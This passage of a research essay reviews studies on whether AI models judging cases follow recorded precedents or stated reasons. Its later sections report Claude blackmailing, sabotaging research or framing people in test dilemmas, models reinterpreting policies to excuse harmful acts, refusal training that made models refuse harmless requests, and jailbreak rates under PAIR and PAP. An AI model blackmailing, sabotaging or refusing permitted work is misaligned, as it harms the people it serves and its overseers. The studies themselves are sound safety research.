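The study had 95 participants in five groups. Three groups, with 35 people in total, came from the Reddit communities r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole (where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts). They decided whether to keep or remove comments, and an answer was correct if it matched what the moderators had done. The other two groups, with 60 crowd workers in total, rated how toxic social media posts were, from 1 to 5. Both groups had seen toxic posts online, but only one had been a target of them. For these two groups, the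 correct answer was the average rating from earlier raters with the same experience.

Participants made decisions using either past cases or written guidelines, and GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks both ways. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with past cases than with guidelines.

| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts | +16.7 | +23.6 |
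| Had seen them and been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains from small samples. The r/Coronavirus participants, for example, judged a single batch of ten comments.

After marking the precedents, participants also gave their own decision, which could differ from the most common one. In the four groups where past cases had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with written guidelines, so the gains depended on making the precedents binding. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, the free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those made with the guidelines. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's tolerance of ambiguous comments explains the difference. Only people made free decisions, because Chen and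 Zhang showed GPT-4 Turbo one past case at a time and never asked it for an overall decision.

People may be better at recognising similar cases than at working out what those cases imply. Counting outcomes relies only on the first ability. It should work well when past decision-makers treated similar cases alike, even if nobody knows their reasons, but badly when two very similar cases differ in the one fact that mattered. The note that the boy's mother dictated is such a case, since its text is nearly the same as that of the original sick-note request.

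The selection step also produces information about reasons, although Chen and Zhang don't use it this way. Suppose a participant marks the sick-note refusal as a precedent for the letter in a colleague's name but not for the mother's dictated note. Of the seven possible readings of the refusal, only {D} (the misled reader) and {D, I} (the misled reader and the borrowed name) fit both marks. A project could therefore work out which reason she attributes to the verdict without asking her. But that would be her reading, and the 82 annotators may have had another reason.

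### Switching the recorded decisions

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied non-binding precedents. They gave a language model a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases, and told it to decide the request by applying the policy to its facts. They then changed either the recorded decisions or the facts of the past cases, and kept the request the same.

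In one example, a customer asks the online games shop Steam to refund a game he bought nine days ago and has played for three hours. He complains that an update removed the online co-operative mode the shop had advertised. The policy guarantees a refund only if the game has been played for less than two hours, and leaves other requests to the shop's discretion. In the three past cases, the customers had the same complaint but weaker claims. One wanted a refund for in-game currency, one had a ban on his account, and one had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours.

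DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the new request in none of six tries when the three past cases were recorded as denials, and in all six tries when the same cases were recorded as approvals. In one approval, it described the missing mode as a valid ground for a refund, "as in similar past cases". The past cases were recorded without reasons, but DeepSeek attributed their outcomes to the complaint that all three customers shared.

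The main experiment used 65 requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, eBay and the US tax authority. All 65 were close calls that DeepSeek had approved in some of four tries and denied in others. For each request, one of the researchers wrote three near-copies that leaned towards approval under the policy and three that leaned towards denial. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the original request. With no past cases, it did so 55.1% of the time.

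| Decisions recorded for the past cases | Past cases with strong claims | Past cases with weak claims |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions from deny to approve raised approvals by an average of 41.7 points (38.5 when the past cases had strong claims and 44.9 when they had weak ones). When no decisions were recorded, past cases with strong claims lowered approvals by 26.2 points compared with past cases with weak claims.

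The recorded decisions also affected other models. On the same public policies, the effect was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. On policies the researchers invented, it was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. When DeepSeek reasoned at length before answering, the effect was 37.5 points, compared with 55.1 in a paired run without such reasoning. But DeepSeek also approved far fewer requests overall with this reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

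### Is this reasoning from precedent?

Yao and colleagues do not compare their results with formal models of precedent. Under the result model, if Steam had refunded a customer who had played for 120 hours, it would have to refund one who made the same complaint after three hours. If it had refused a customer who had played for 40 minutes, it would have to refuse one who had played for three hours. Both recorded decisions conflict with the policy, and these combinations produced the highest and lowest approval rates in the table, 73.6% and 5.6%. To that extent DeepSeek behaved like a court that follows precedent, though it had been told to apply the written policy.

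The result model does not explain the other combinations. Under that model, a refusal after 120 hours of play does not determine the outcome of a request after three hours. But when the past cases had weak claims and were recorded as denials, DeepSeek approved only 28.7% of requests, about half as many as without any past cases. This comparison assumes that most of the near-copies differ from their originals in the way the Steam examples do, which may not be true of all of them.

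The missing reasons could explain why these refusals had such a strong effect. The banned customer may have been refused because of the ban, or because Steam doesn't accept complaints about the co-operative mode. Only the second reason would count against the new customer. A reader who knows just the outcome cannot rule out that second reason, and might reasonably become less willing to approve the request. A record stating "refused because of the ban" would remove the doubt. This is an inference, because Yao and colleagues did not test past cases with reasons attached.

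If DeepSeek had inferred general reasons from the recorded outcomes, some of them should also have carried over to other requests under the same policy. In a separate run, Yao and colleagues replaced each request's near-copies with those of a different request under the same policy. Switching the recorded decisions then changed approvals by 9.0 points, which was barely distinguishable from zero, compared with 42.7 points for the request's own near-copies. The results suggest that DeepSeek mostly followed the decisions in cases that looked nearly identical. But the two sets of past cases also involved different facts and rules, so similarity may not be the only cause of the difference.

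The effect of the facts hardly depended on similarity. It was 29.0 points with near-copies of the request and 22.3 with near-copies of another request. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. DeepSeek may distinguish the request from the stronger cases by what it lacks, as a lawyer distinguishes a precedent, but give weight to differences that the policy doesn't make decisive. Or strong cases may make an average one look worse. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

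Giving a model facts without outcomes can also be worse than giving it no examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested language models on detecting posts that promote illegal goods and services. A Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabeled example posts than with no examples, but the examples helped when they were labeled.

### The human check and its limits

The stronger cases might have lowered approvals by drawing attention to a real weakness in the request. Yao and colleagues tested this by asking three annotators to judge 40 of the 65 requests and 20 of the past cases. The annotators saw the policy and the facts but not the recorded decisions or the researcher's answers. They judged each item independently, then agreed on an answer. For all 20 past cases, their answer matched that of the researcher who had written them.

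People thought that 19 of the requests deserved approval, 20 deserved denial, and one lacked enough information to decide. The stronger cases lowered DeepSeek's approvals by 24.6 points for requests people would approve and 23.3 points for those they would deny. If the stronger cases were exposing real weaknesses, approvals should have fallen mainly in the second group. The drop in the first group means that DeepSeek often moved away from the answer people considered correct. With so few requests, though, the true difference between the two groups could be as large as about 25 points in either direction.

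The study also covers a narrow set of conditions. The requests were close calls for DeepSeek, and past decisions might have much less effect on other requests. For the public policies, one person wrote the requests and their near-copies. Each decision came from one call to a model, which was given a short list of facts. Most of the past cases were more similar to the request than those a company would usually find in its records.

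Yao and colleagues also tried a remedy for wrongly recorded decisions. They reversed a quarter of the decisions in a collection of past cases, then had a language model decide each case again from its facts before showing it to DeepSeek. They aimed to cut the resulting shift in DeepSeek's decisions by at least 70%, but the estimated cuts were 31% to 50%, partly because the checking model made its own mistakes. An unplanned analysis suggested that the check removed most of the distortion caused by the reversed decisions themselves. Such a check needs a written policy for deciding the old cases again, which the sick-note project lacks because its votes are meant to help establish one.

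### Training on refusals with and without reasons

If a missing reason causes trouble, adding one should help a model handle new cases. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on 500 harmful requests in three ways. The models learned either to give every request the same short refusal, or to reason before answering, using detailed safety rules in one version and a brief rule with some example cases in the other. The researchers then disguised harmful requests with two techniques, PAIR and PAP. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each model complied.

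| Training | Llama 3 8B, PAIR | Llama 3 8B, PAP | Deepthought 8B, PAIR | Deepthought 8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Bare refusals | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Detailed rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Brief rule with cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |

In three of the four comparisons, models trained on bare refusals resisted the attacks better than models trained on reasoning with cases. But Jin and colleagues report that training on bare refusals also made the models refuse many harmless requests. That would be expected if the models inferred far too broad a reason for the refusals. An explanation gives a model some indication of when not to refuse.

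The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, however, because the models trained on bare refusals learned one fixed sentence, while the others learned varied answers as well as reasoning. The reasons also came from language models, so they are not evidence of why any person thought a request should be refused. Jin and colleagues' final method trains a model by trial and error with rewards. In their experiments, a refusal earned the full reward if it came with any reasoning and nothing if it came with none. They chose this rule because the reasoning nearly always seemed sensible once the model had refused. The method therefore teaches a model to give reasons without checking whether they are the right ones.

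Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic found a larger benefit when they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), they measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when doing so would serve its goals. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. Training on versions rewritten so that the assistant was more likely to discuss its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%.

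With nearly three times as much text of this kind, the rate fell to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues matched that result with one twenty-eighth as much text by using conversations in which the assistant advised users about ethical dilemmas. In the tests, the model itself faces the dilemma, so what it learned extended to cases quite different from those in the conversations. But the researchers changed the quality of the responses along with the reasons. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%. That step could have improved the advice, the reasons for it, or both.

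### The same verdicts with different reasons

The closest thing to a test of the reason itself is an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of a small Llama model on identical conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, each copy had been trained on many documents explaining the preferences. One copy's documents attributed them to the assistant valuing affordable things, and the other's to it valuing American things.

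The two models then gave different answers to questions unrelated to cheese. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The recorded choices were the same, so the difference must come from the documents.

The documents explained a general value and, unlike a written opinion on a case, were not attached to individual choices. Models that read the documents but never saw the cheese conversations also moved towards the value, though less than models that saw both. So part of the effect comes from learning the value, not from using it to interpret the choices. The demonstration is also small and uses an artificial preference. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), other researchers apply this kind of training to three models at a larger scale, with between 1 million and 1 billion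 words or word fragments of text.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a set of five rules: the rules alone, the rules with explanations of the values behind them, and the rules with many specific sub-rules. Both additions improved behaviour in new situations. One model reinterpreted its own policies to excuse harmful actions 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. Explanations therefore prevented this failure better than a similar amount of further instruction.

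### Reasons attached to individual choices

Robotics research has come closer to attaching reasons to individual verdicts. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. In every pair of examples, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A system that learns from these choices could conclude that the person likes red, and would then choose a small red box over a large blue one. Adding the person's reason, "because it picks up the large box", rules out that conclusion.

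Their method represents each robot movement as a vector, φ, and each reason as another vector, ψ. It splits the movement into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Training then makes the system explain the person's choice mainly by the first part. In one version, the second part must score both options equally. When the researchers changed the conditions, for example by swapping colours, the method judged preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the alternatives tested, one of which ignored the reasons. It also applied a reason from one task, such as avoiding collisions, to another.

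Hwang and colleagues added reasons and changed the training method, so the gain doesn't show how much the reasons alone helped. Their method also treats the stated reason as the true one. If an annotator wrote "it's dishonest" about the sick note but had reacted to the boy's age, the system would learn to ignore age. If either reason would have been enough for her, the system would still learn only the one she wrote down.

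Most existing datasets include no reasons, so researchers have language models write them. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trains a model on about 40,500 examples with explanations, then has it write explanations for choices that have none. *RationalRewards* (2026) does something similar for choices between images, and about 72% of the generated reasons passed a check for consistency with the recorded choice. These reasons are credited to the choices afterward, and they may make a label more useful for training whether or not they were the actual reasons for it.

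Such reasons seem to help on tasks with correct answers. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared models trained on labels alone with models trained on labels and explanations, testing both on types of language task absent from their training. Labels alone improved performance, and explanations improved it further, especially in smaller models. But knowing what makes a sentence ambiguous is different from knowing which of several good objections decided a vote. To judge whether a sentence is ambiguous, any reason that reliably leads to the correct answer is good enough, whoever wrote it. For *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), for instance, GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that led to correct answers.

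None of these experiments isolates what a stated reason adds to a precedent. A test would need to change only the reason and keep the cases and verdicts the same. For the sick note, a researcher could give a model the refusal with no reason, with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, with the reason that the school would be misled, or with the reason that the user is a minor. The model would then decide whether to write the letter in a colleague's name and the note the boy's mother dictated. If it uses the reasons, it should be more likely to refuse the letter after reading the one about deception, and the dictated note after reading the one about age. If its answers are the same in all four versions, it is relying on the outcome or on how it already handles sick notes.
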